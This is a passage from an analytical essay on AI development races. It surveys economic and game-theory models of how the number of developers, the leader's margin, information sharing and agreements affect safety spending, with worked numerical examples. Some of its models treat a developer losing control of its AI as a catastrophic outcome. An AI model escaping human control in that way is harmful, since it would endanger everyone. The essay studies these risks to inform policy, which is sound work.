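Neither distribution accounts for how developers affect each other's progress. They buy similar chips, read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. Shared progress raises all of them equally, so it doesn't change the gap. With normal draws, a correlation of 0.75 between developers halves every gap, however many developers there are. The top two of five developers with that correlation would be closer together than the top two of twenty independent ones. A short lead is therefore weak evidence that there are many developers.

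Followers also learn directly from the leader through distillation. This brings them closer without taking them past it, so the lead comes to depend on how quickly rivals can copy. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation halves the American lead over China, and this effect on the gap doesn't depend on the number of developers.

New developers aren't fresh draws from the same distribution either, because most start with less compute and fewer researchers than the leaders. In the late-2026 table, four developers trail by seven months or more, and Anthropic's lead would be the same without them. One more developer at that distance adds to *n* but doesn't change the leader's choice in the race model. An entrant that starts level with the leader would make a large difference. Newcomers may also draw money and researchers away from existing developers, which the race model leaves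 out. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues includes something similar. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), fragmentation in that model shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed.

### Whether knowing about rivals makes a race safer

In the race model, giving teams information about capabilities never makes the race safer than if they had none. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where true knowledge does harm. Neither private nor public knowledge is always safer than the other. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, public knowledge is safer when μ is below about 1.7 and riskier above it. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if every team was weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. If capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous if the top two teams are close,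 and the chance of that falls more slowly.

The simple model assumes that the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead give that state a better chance of winning, and vary how much a small advantage improves that chance. They find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when small advantages nearly settle the race. With enmity at 0.9, for example, public knowledge becomes riskier once a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins more than about 65 per cent of the time. In less predictable races, public knowledge reduces risk, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

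They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States then built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate public numbers might have prevented some of this buildup. However, the example concerns how many weapons a state built and offers little evidence about how carefully anyone built them.

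Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, argue that secrecy makes restraint harder. They model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and this risk can grow as that firm moves further above it. If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for the threshold or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are equilibria, as in the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its progress until it deploys a model. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so breaking the restraint becomes more attractive.

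The two results differ because each team in the race model chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and information lets each punish the other for sprinting. Real developers respond to one another over months, which favours openness. But Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms, so it is unclear how well this works with more.

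### An experiment with people who fall behind

The race model assumes that teams calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself, 2.4 rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe.

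The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. The winner could lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Both players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so the game was closest to the case where everyone knows everything.

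The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held up. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. In the group with a 10 per cent maximum, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

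The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the other player's previous move. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so. The evidence on the gap is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis did not account for each person's first move. After rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, a larger lead went with slightly more Unsafe choices.

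That reversal may occur because people who habitually choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which could hide a real effect of being behind. Unlike in the race model, a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, so nobody had to worry about a rival causing a disaster. The experiment is at best modest evidence that people take more risks when they are behind.

Every race in the experiment had two competitors, so we can't learn from it how the number of competitors affects safety. Its results do suggest that a larger version should test how people respond to several rivals. If people copy any rival that takes risks, a bigger group would play less safely, because it is more likely that at least one member has just taken a risk. But if they copy what most of the others do, the size of the group might hardly matter.

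### One prize, one finish and one level of enmity

Armstrong and colleagues describe their model as a simplification. Three of its assumptions affect whether the lead or the number matters more.

The model assumes a single prize, but in practice several AI companies can earn large revenues at once, and losing the lead does not mean losing everything. Sharing the prize works like a reduction in enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by the winner to donate part of its profits, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. Suppose the winner pledges half, and every team values the donated money as highly as its own success. Enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. When capabilities are public and μ = 1, the disaster risk for three teams drops from 53 to 32 per cent. For twenty teams it drops only from 90 to 81 per cent,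 because the gaps between them are usually too small for the leader to take full precautions, even at the lower enmity.

The race in the model also has a single finish, whereas the lead in AI has changed hands many times, and a developer that falls behind in October may lead in December. A team that expects another chance has less reason to gamble on this one, although a series of finishes also gives it more occasions to cut corners. In a race with many steps, the losers run dangerous tests too. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this case for two states, counting the loser's precautions as well as the winner's towards overall safety. Each state then relies partly on the other's caution. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.5 and neither state knows its own or the other's capability, the states choose a safety level a quarter lower than they would if only the winner's precautions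 counted.

Finally, the model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement, and this changes the result for public capabilities. Each rival then sets its own limit on the leader's safety, equal to that rival's gap divided by its enmity, and the lowest limit applies. If the runner-up is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, it limits the leader to a safety level of 0.5. A third team that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 lowers that limit to 0.3.

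The number of developers therefore matters even when the lead stays the same, because each additional one might set the lowest limit. A developer further behind can still set it. For example, a developer six months behind restricts the leader more than one two months behind if its enmity is more than three times as high.

A larger lead may not even reduce the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states competing over risky technologies. They find that a state that is behind waits to use such a technology until it catches up, provided that the two states are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of an earlier version, a larger gap makes disaster more likely when the two are bitter enemies.

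## What economic models say about two, three and more laboratories

The race model keeps the same teams from start to finish, but economists who study patent races let firms quit. In these races, several firms pay for research but only the first to finish gets the patent, so a firm that expects to lose does best to stop spending. A lead can therefore change how many firms are racing.

### When a follower gives up

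Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, worked out when even a very small lead drives everybody else out. Suppose a patent is worth 100, and a firm can take one research step a month at a cost of 5 or two steps a month at a cost of 15. The leader has eight steps to go and the follower has ten. At double speed, the follower would finish in five months, spend 75 and keep 25. But the leader can see this and speed up too, finishing in four months, spending 60 and keeping 40. The follower loses at any pace, so it quits at once, and the leader takes one step a month and keeps 60.

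Nineteen followers two steps behind would quit for the same reason, so the size of the lead alone decides the outcome. This holds only if the leader can see what its followers are doing in time to respond, and no follower can leapfrog the leader with a lucky discovery. Otherwise, a follower has a reason to stay in the race.

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled a race in which progress depends on chance but is faster on average for a firm that spends more. They found that the leader spends more than the follower, and that both spend more as the gap closes. The leader spends more because it has more at stake. Suppose the prize is 100 and two firms are level with one step to go. If each expects to spend 20 from there, being level is worth 30 to each, which is half the prize minus 20. If one firm is instead a step ahead, it gets 100 if it makes the next advance and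 falls back to 30 if the follower does, so it has 70 at stake. The follower has 30 at stake, the difference between drawing level and losing.

A follower with so little at stake may quit if staying in the race has a high minimum cost, as training a frontier AI model does. Having more firms at the front can also discourage those further back. If four firms were already level, a fifth that caught up would win only one time in five, so catching up would be worth at most 20.

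In AI, followers have mostly kept competing. Five of the developers in the late-2026 table were six to ten months behind in June and were still releasing models. The lead has changed hands often, followers can copy the leader cheaply through distillation, and a developer in fifth place can still sell its models. This could change if a leader's AI began to speed up its own research. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled two competing economies to find when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting limit on the rival's ability to compete. It warns against overreacting to leads that will fade and against underestimating the conditions that make an early advantage last.

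### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe for everyone. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. The paper also finds a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it, though firms still race.

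A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Firms get equal shares of 60 units to spend on speed or safety. A firm's chance of being first equals its share of total spending on speed. If it spends nothing on safety, its AGI is certain to cause a disaster, and each unit it spends on safety lowers that chance by four percentage points. The winner gains 1 if its AGI is safe, the others gain nothing, and every firm loses 1 if there is a disaster.

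| Firms | Units each | Each firm's speed spending | Total speed spending | Chance of disaster | Value of being first | Value if a rival is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 40% | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 12 | 3.4 | 17.1 | 66% | −0.31 | −0.66 |
| 20 | 3 | 1.0 | 19.3 | 92% | −0.84 | −0.92 |

In the first row, a firm that moves a tiny amount from safety to speed raises its chance of being first at a rate of 4.4 percentage points per unit moved. Being first is worth 0.6 more than being beaten, so the firm gains about 0.027 per unit. But its AGI also becomes more likely to cause a disaster, by four percentage points per unit. A disaster turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, and the added risk matters only in the one case in three where the firm wins, so the expected loss is also about 0.027 per unit. The gain and loss cancel, so the firm has no reason to change how it divides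 its effort between safety and speed.

With five firms, being first has a negative value, but losing is worse, because a rival's disaster does a firm just as much harm as its own would. A firm that left the race would still face the danger and would give up its chance of the prize. Dziuda says in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

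The critical number lies between three and four firms in this example, but it depends entirely on the inputs, so a regulator could not simply look it up. With a pool of 120 units, it would lie between six and seven.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, this can lower the risk of catastrophe, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are only two or three. The simple model above has no arrival dates, so it doesn't reproduce this reversal.

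In their model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its rivals slow down too, and a cautious public project can have a similar effect. According to the Harris School of Public Policy article, this may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep up.

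*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, treating the decision to deploy AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms rush into an investment with a negative expected value. It finds that well-designed private liability and sharing the prize both weaken the incentive to rush. It also finds that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

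Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn (2025), the danger begins with two competitors, and additional players make everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible in equilibrium. The effect of a third firm can thus depend on whether a model's competitors choose how far to go, as in the 2025 paper, or how to divide scarce resources, as in the 2026 paper.

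### The hurdle for slowing down

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan gives an explicit formula for the effect of the number of developers. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

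A slower developer has more time to learn how to make each stage safe, but it also spends more months exposed to a dangerous model. Gan defines the *value of a month*, or *V*, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard *H* from a month's delay, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. With Gan's main numbers, *V* is positive and grows as developers spend more on research. Without safety learning, *V* would be negative, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

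Consider *N* identical developers, one of which is thinking about delaying by a month.

- The delay postpones its earnings, which costs it a fraction *r* of their value.
- It also lowers the developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e to the power κ, so κ measures how much speed matters. The loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of what the developer stands to gain, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
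- The benefit to the developer is only *V*/*N*, because it causes only one *N*th of the total risk.

The developer therefore accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is greater than *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or equivalently if *V* is greater than *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. If all developers delay together, nobody's odds change and they count the whole benefit, so *V* only has to exceed *r*.

The difference between the two hurdles has two parts. The *hazard externality*, (*N* − 1)*r*, arises because each developer ignores the harm it may do to the others. The *contest* part, κ(*N* − 1)π, arises because each can take the prize from the others. For three developers, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The hurdle without a common rule is then 0.25 + 0.5 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month, which is 33 times the 0.25 per cent hurdle under a common rule.

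In the model, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent with two developers and 10.6 per cent with four. Research takes up 11 per cent of compute with two developers, 50 per cent with three and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, with four or five. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

These developers all start level, so the effect comes from their number alone. In the model, a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with one time in three if all three start level. By the same formula, it would win 38 per cent of the time against four such rivals and 11 per cent against nineteen.

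### How much the probabilities rest on judgment

The 75 per cent for three developers is an input. Gan took it, and the 18 months that the period lasts at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The model calculates how the probability changes from 75 per cent when a developer leaves or joins, and that change depends on the assumed size of the prize, π. If π is 0.25 instead of 0.5, three developers spend 8 per cent of their compute on research and the probability falls to 49 per cent. If it is 0.75, they spend 95 per cent and the probability rises to 81 per cent. Raising π from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the probability about as much as changing the number of developers from two to four.

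Gan also tries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle for three developers is then 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. In surveys that Gan cites, the median estimate among AI researchers is lower, at 5 to 10 per cent. The calibration fails below about 12 per cent, because developers would spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize to win. It also fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months. Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely, or progress very fast, therefore can't use Gan's probabilities as they stand.

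How much each part of the hurdle contributes is also uncertain. In the main case, a common rule would cut the risk from 75 to 6 per cent. Removing only the contest would cut it to 12 per cent, and removing only the hazard externality to 33 per cent. These two reductions add up to more than the full reduction because the two effects multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm acts as though the prize were three times as attractive. The contest explains 65 per cent of the difference in the main case, and 44 per cent when the full-speed probability is 25 per cent, averaged over the two orders in which the parts can be removed.

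### When each developer brings its own risk

The results so far assume that the total risk from *N* developers working at the same pace does not depend on *N*, so each of twenty developers would create a twentieth of it. Gan also considers the opposite case, in which each developer adds a fixed risk, equal to a third of the three-developer total. The hazard externality then stops growing with *N*. The contest part becomes 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π. It is largest with three developers, because in a bigger field each has a smaller chance of the prize but just as much other business to lose in a catastrophe.

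The hurdle is 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.3 per cent for three, 7.5 per cent for five and 3.5 per cent for twenty. The table compares the two cases. Gan's calculations stop at five developers, so the figures for twenty come from extending the formulas. The ranges are interpolated between research shares for which Gan gives the risk.

| Developers | Research share if total risk is fixed | Probability of catastrophe | Research share if each adds its own risk | Probability of catastrophe |
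|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 25–50% | 51–60% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 25–50% | 83–90% |
| 20 | 95% | 81% | 3–8% | 93–99% |

If total risk is fixed, going from four developers to twenty changes nothing, since all four are already racing as hard as they can. If each developer adds its own risk, each of twenty developers is far more cautious than each of three would be, but the total risk is still higher. Total risk also rises with every added developer in the cases Gan calculates, although this is a numerical result and not a general proof. A survey of individual developers' behaviour could therefore find more caution in a larger field even as total risk grew.

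### What one developer's restraint achieves

If one of three developers cut its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the share that a common rule would set, and its two rivals did not respond, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 per cent. In Gan's model, the rivals also cut their research, from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the probability falls to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut by one developer, to 10 per cent of compute, achieves 30 per cent of the reduction from a common rule at that level. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again, and an accord on safety audits such as the White House Accord does not remove that incentive.

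When one developer holds back, its rivals may not slow down at all. Their chances of winning improve, which gives them more to lose from a catastrophe but also more to gain from an extra month of speed. Gan shows that a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of a developer's other business, where *N* is the number of developers. For two developers, this is always true. For three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and Gan's main case is exactly at that threshold. It must be more than 15 times as large for five developers and more than 360 times for twenty. In large fields, rivals would probably respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

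The direct effect also shrinks. If total risk is fixed and one of twenty developers stops while the others continue at full speed, the probability falls only from 81 to about 80 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments by a single firm. The disagreement matters most when there are more developers, since even in Gan's model one developer's restraint leads a rival to slow down.

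### If every developer published its findings

Gan then supposes that every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about capability. They all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the prize no longer rewards speed. Each developer's research now brings everybody's arrival forward by one *N*th as much and adds one *N*th as much to everybody's risk. The two factors of one *N*th cancel, and the hurdle falls to *r*, as it does under a common rule.

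The result holds for three, five or twenty developers. With full publication, no developer lags behind another and all are near-peers, yet they move at the coordinated pace. In this model, close rivals cause racing only because each of them could pull ahead.

The proposal faces serious practical problems. A developer that publishes late has a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan treats full publication as a benchmark and does not claim that it would enforce itself. The model also counts only the danger of developers losing control over AI, leaving out the danger from new groups that could use the published findings to build powerful systems.

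### Teams that copy whoever is winning

The developers in these models calculate their best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead study a population of teams that tend to copy more successful teams. Each team either follows safety precautions or ignores them. A team that ignores them works *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it.

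If all the teams are safe, they share a prize that arrives at normal speed, and if all are unsafe, they share one that arrives *s* times as fast but survives only with probability 1 − *p*. The number of teams cancels out, so they are collectively better off being safe when (1 − *p*)*s* is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

The number of teams does matter when teams copy each other. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if every other team is safe too, whereas unsafe teams always split it among themselves. Han and colleagues compare the two strategies across all possible mixtures of *N* teams and find that safe conduct spreads more easily only if the disaster probability *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(*NHₙs*), where *Hₙ* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. Between the two thresholds is what they call the dilemma zone, where teams would be better off safe but tend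 to become unsafe. With *s* = 1.5, the zone begins at a disaster probability of 33 per cent for any number of teams.

| Teams | The dilemma zone ends at a disaster probability of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 20 | 99% |

Most of the harm from adding teams has already occurred by the time there are three. With twenty, only near-certain disaster would deter them, because a single unsafe team in the group takes the whole prize. Making the disaster harm all the competitors does not change either threshold when the race is short. A safe team that faces an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster. This shows that the model defines disaster narrowly, since a real one could harm people far more than missing a prize would.

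When the prize is a long way off, everyday revenue matters more, and teams can instead be more cautious than is best for them collectively. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that case. Extra teams enlarge the dilemma zone here too.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is a rough check on the two-team case, because its unsafe players also moved 1.5 times as fast. The model implies that two teams should drift towards unsafe conduct at a disaster probability of 60 per cent and towards safe conduct at 90 per cent, but participants chose Unsafe equally often at both. The experiment's payoffs differ from the model's, but the result is still a reason not to take the model's exact thresholds literally.

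### Waiting for a rival to go first

A close rival can also make a developer slower. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the product is safe, while a private test may miss a flaw. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays for some of the harm and withdraws the product. The two products may share a flaw, so each firm can learn from the other's release.

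In the following example, with invented numbers, there is a 40 per cent chance that both products are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. A safe product earns 1 per period across the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 2.5 in damages. Firms that release together split profits and damages equally, and a firm that releases first keeps most of the market later. The entries are one firm's expected earnings over two periods.

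| What the firm and its rival do first | Useless tests; first mover keeps 60% of the market | Perfect tests; first mover keeps 90% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It releases, the rival waits | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| It waits, the rival releases | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0.30 |

In the first column, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Neither releases, because each would rather let the other take the risk, although both would earn money if they released together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The second column is an assurance game. Both firms do best if they wait for the test results, but a firm that expects its rival to release does better by releasing too. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both release without waiting a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

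In this model, a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the first mover's advantage grows and as the two products' risks become more alike. If one product is safe, a similar one probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face a successful rival that already holds most of the market. Distillation and shared training methods may be making the risks of AI products more alike. As the probability of a flaw rises, the outcome changes from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry. When the risk is very high, neither firm releases its product, with or without competition.

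With more than two firms, both problems could plausibly get worse. If nineteen followers can all learn from one firm's release, each has less reason to go first. Each firm also has more rivals whose early release it might fear. But waiting to learn is useful only if a failed release can be withdrawn, as a faulty customer-service system can be. If a rival's mistake put AI beyond anyone's control, other firms could not learn from it in time.

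### Where the models disagree

Much of the disagreement over the number of developers comes from three assumptions, the first of which is about resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool, so a new firm leaves each of the others with less for safety. Gan gives every new developer its own compute, so the total grows. For AI, the fixed pool is probably closer to the truth over a year or two, because factories can make only so many advanced chips and a newcomer's chips would otherwise go to somebody else. Over a longer period, a newcomer's money helps pay for new factories, and the total grows.

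The second assumption concerns whether developers add separate risks. If they all use similar methods and their models share the same flaw, a tenth developer adds little danger beyond what the first nine created, and Gan's fixed total is reasonable. If disasters come from separate accidents or decisions, each developer adds its own risk, and a larger field is more dangerous even if each developer is more careful. But correlated risk also makes a race to the bottom more likely in the model of Choi and colleagues.

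The last assumption in Gan's model is that the prize stays the same size however many developers compete for it, so the contest part of the hurdle can never exceed 22.5 per cent a month. The prize might instead grow in proportion to the number of developers, perhaps because each one opens up new uses for AI. If each developer also adds its own risk, the hurdle for twenty developers would then be about 11 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent. Each of the twenty would race harder than each of three, which reverses Gan's result for that case.

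## How many parties an agreement can hold

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. A developer might still keep its pledge if breaking it would lead its rivals to speed up too. Economists have studied this problem most closely in price-fixing, where firms agree on a high price but cannot sue a member that undercuts it.

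### When the threat of retaliation is enough

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work out when such an agreement can last. In their basic case, *n* firms sell the same product at the same cost and share the customers equally. At the agreed price, they earn a total profit of 1 each period. Each firm values profit next period at a fraction δ, called the *discount factor*, of the same profit now. If δ is 0.9, a pound next period is worth 90 pence now.

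- A firm that keeps to the price earns 1/*n* in every period. With later periods discounted, this is worth (1/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 1/[*n*(1 − δ)].
- A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns 1, but only once. The others then drop their prices to cost for good, and nobody makes a profit again.
- Keeping to the price is therefore at least as good if 1/[*n*(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, or equivalently if δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

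For cooperation to last, the discount factor, which is the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, must be at least 0.67 with three firms, 0.80 with five and 0.95 with twenty. A firm among twenty earns only a twentieth of the profit by cooperating, so it has little to lose if cooperation ends and a lot to gain by taking everyone else's customers.

In AI, the agreed price becomes an agreed pace, undercutting becomes a sprint that wins customers while the others hold back, and the price war becomes a return to racing. Ivaldi and colleagues note that retaliation works only if it hurts the cheater enough and is in the others' own interest. Developers would usually be willing to race again, since nobody gains by holding back alone. But racing would also bring back the danger that the agreement had reduced, so rivals might overlook a small breach. A developer that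 expected them to do so would have less reason to comply.

A period is the time that a breach goes unanswered. A firm that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year could keep a twenty-firm agreement if the others detected breaches within about six months, and a five-firm agreement if they detected them within a little over two years. Impatience alone would therefore not rule out a large agreement among AI developers, provided they could monitor one another.

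In Bruttel's experiments with pairs of price-setting firms, a higher threshold made price-fixing less likely, although in the theory the margin by which a firm clears the threshold makes no difference. The thresholds are therefore better read as a measure of how difficult an agreement is than as a sharp limit on the number of parties.

### Firms of different strength

The size of the lead matters too. A firm with lower costs than its rival has less to fear from a price war, because it can still make a profit at a price that only covers the rival's costs. Two equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain collusion. By Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, a cost advantage equal to a quarter of the stronger firm's profit margin raises the minimum to 0.67, the same as for three equal firms. If the stronger firm gets 57 per cent of the market instead of half, the minimum falls to 0.57.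 A leading AI developer might likewise demand better terms than its rivals, so an agreement that gave everyone the same terms could fail.

The basic condition also assumes that a cheater can serve the whole market. Ivaldi and colleagues report a result by Olivier Compte and others for firms with limited capacity. If the firms other than the largest could not together serve all the customers, the threshold is the largest firm's share of total capacity. With equal firms, that is 0.33 for three, 0.20 for five and 0.05 for twenty. Cooperation is therefore easier in a larger group, because a cheater with little capacity can't take many customers. Twenty equal firms fit this case only if no more than about 5 per cent of the industry's capacity is spare, but AI developers that are short of chips may be in a similar position when they compete for customers.

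AI developers are in a different position if they are competing to be the first to build a very powerful AI, since the winner might come out ahead without enough capacity to serve every customer.

### A prize that ends the repetition

The threat of retaliation works only if firms expect to remain in the market long enough to retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that face a probability ρ, in each period, of an innovation that drives existing firms out of the market. Each firm then discounts the future by δ(1 − ρ) instead of δ. If the same reasoning is applied to *n* firms, even perfectly patient firms can keep an agreement only if ρ is at most 1/*n*, which is 33 per cent per period for three firms, 20 per cent for five and 5 per cent for twenty.

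In that calculation, cheating doesn't change anyone's chance of making the innovation. But in AI, the secret work that breaks an agreement may be the work that produces the breakthrough. To use invented numbers, suppose the industry earns 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.98, and a breach earns a full period's profit plus some chance of a decisive prize worth 100.

| Developers | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it with a 10% chance of the prize | Value of breaking it with a 1% chance of the prize |
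|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 11 | 2 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 11 | 2 |

If a developer that breaks the agreement has a 10 per cent chance of winning the prize, three developers would keep the agreement, but five or twenty would not. At 1 per cent, all three groups would keep it. With a prize of 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance, breaking the agreement would be worth 101, and not even two developers would keep it. A developer's chance of winning depends largely on its lag, because one that is a year behind is unlikely to finish first before the others respond. Twenty developers with only one near the front might therefore keep an agreement that five evenly matched developers would break.

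Aschenbrenner argued similarly that an arms-control agreement between states on superintelligence would be very unstable, because breaking out would be too easy and a state that fell months behind might never catch up. His argument, like the table, depends on how large the prize looks to those who might seek it. The table leaves out the possibility that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, which would deter some developers from cheating.

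### When nobody wants to race alone

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) makes this possibility its main argument. In its model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause, and if both pause, nothing changes. A side that builds first loses control of its AI with probability *p*, which is a catastrophe for both. Otherwise it wins, and the other side loses as much as the winner gains. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives one side's average score if a win scores 1 and a catastrophe scores −9.

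| What the two sides do | Chance of catastrophe 5% | Chance of catastrophe 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses, the other builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, building scores higher whatever the other side does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, building scores higher only if the other side builds too, so it is an assurance game. The game changes when the risk *p* equals *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* the harm from a catastrophe. At that risk, which is 10 per cent with these numbers, building alone has an expected value of zero. The formula doesn't include the harm of losing to a rival, although people often cite it as the reason for racing.

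For someone who thinks winning would be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, the crossover is at 50 per cent. One commenter on the essay suggests that people in power might see it this way, since superintelligence might let them live for a very long time.

The essay concludes that both sides would keep a treaty without enforcement once each was sure of the other, and that verification is the hard part. Near the crossover, however, they need to be very sure. Pausing is better only if the other side will pause with probability of at least (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). This threshold is 44 per cent when the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, but 90 per cent when the chance of catastrophe is 11 per cent. The essay cites Amodei and Elon Musk as putting the risk at 10 per cent or more, so people with views like theirs might still need a lot of reassurance.

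That reassurance is harder to get with more parties. If each of the other parties independently has a 0.9 probability of joining, the probability that they all join is 0.81 with three parties in total, 0.66 with five and 0.14 with twenty. The next table shows how likely a catastrophe must be before a party does better by pausing, assuming that the essay's scores apply to any number of parties and that everyone who builds has an equal chance of finishing first.

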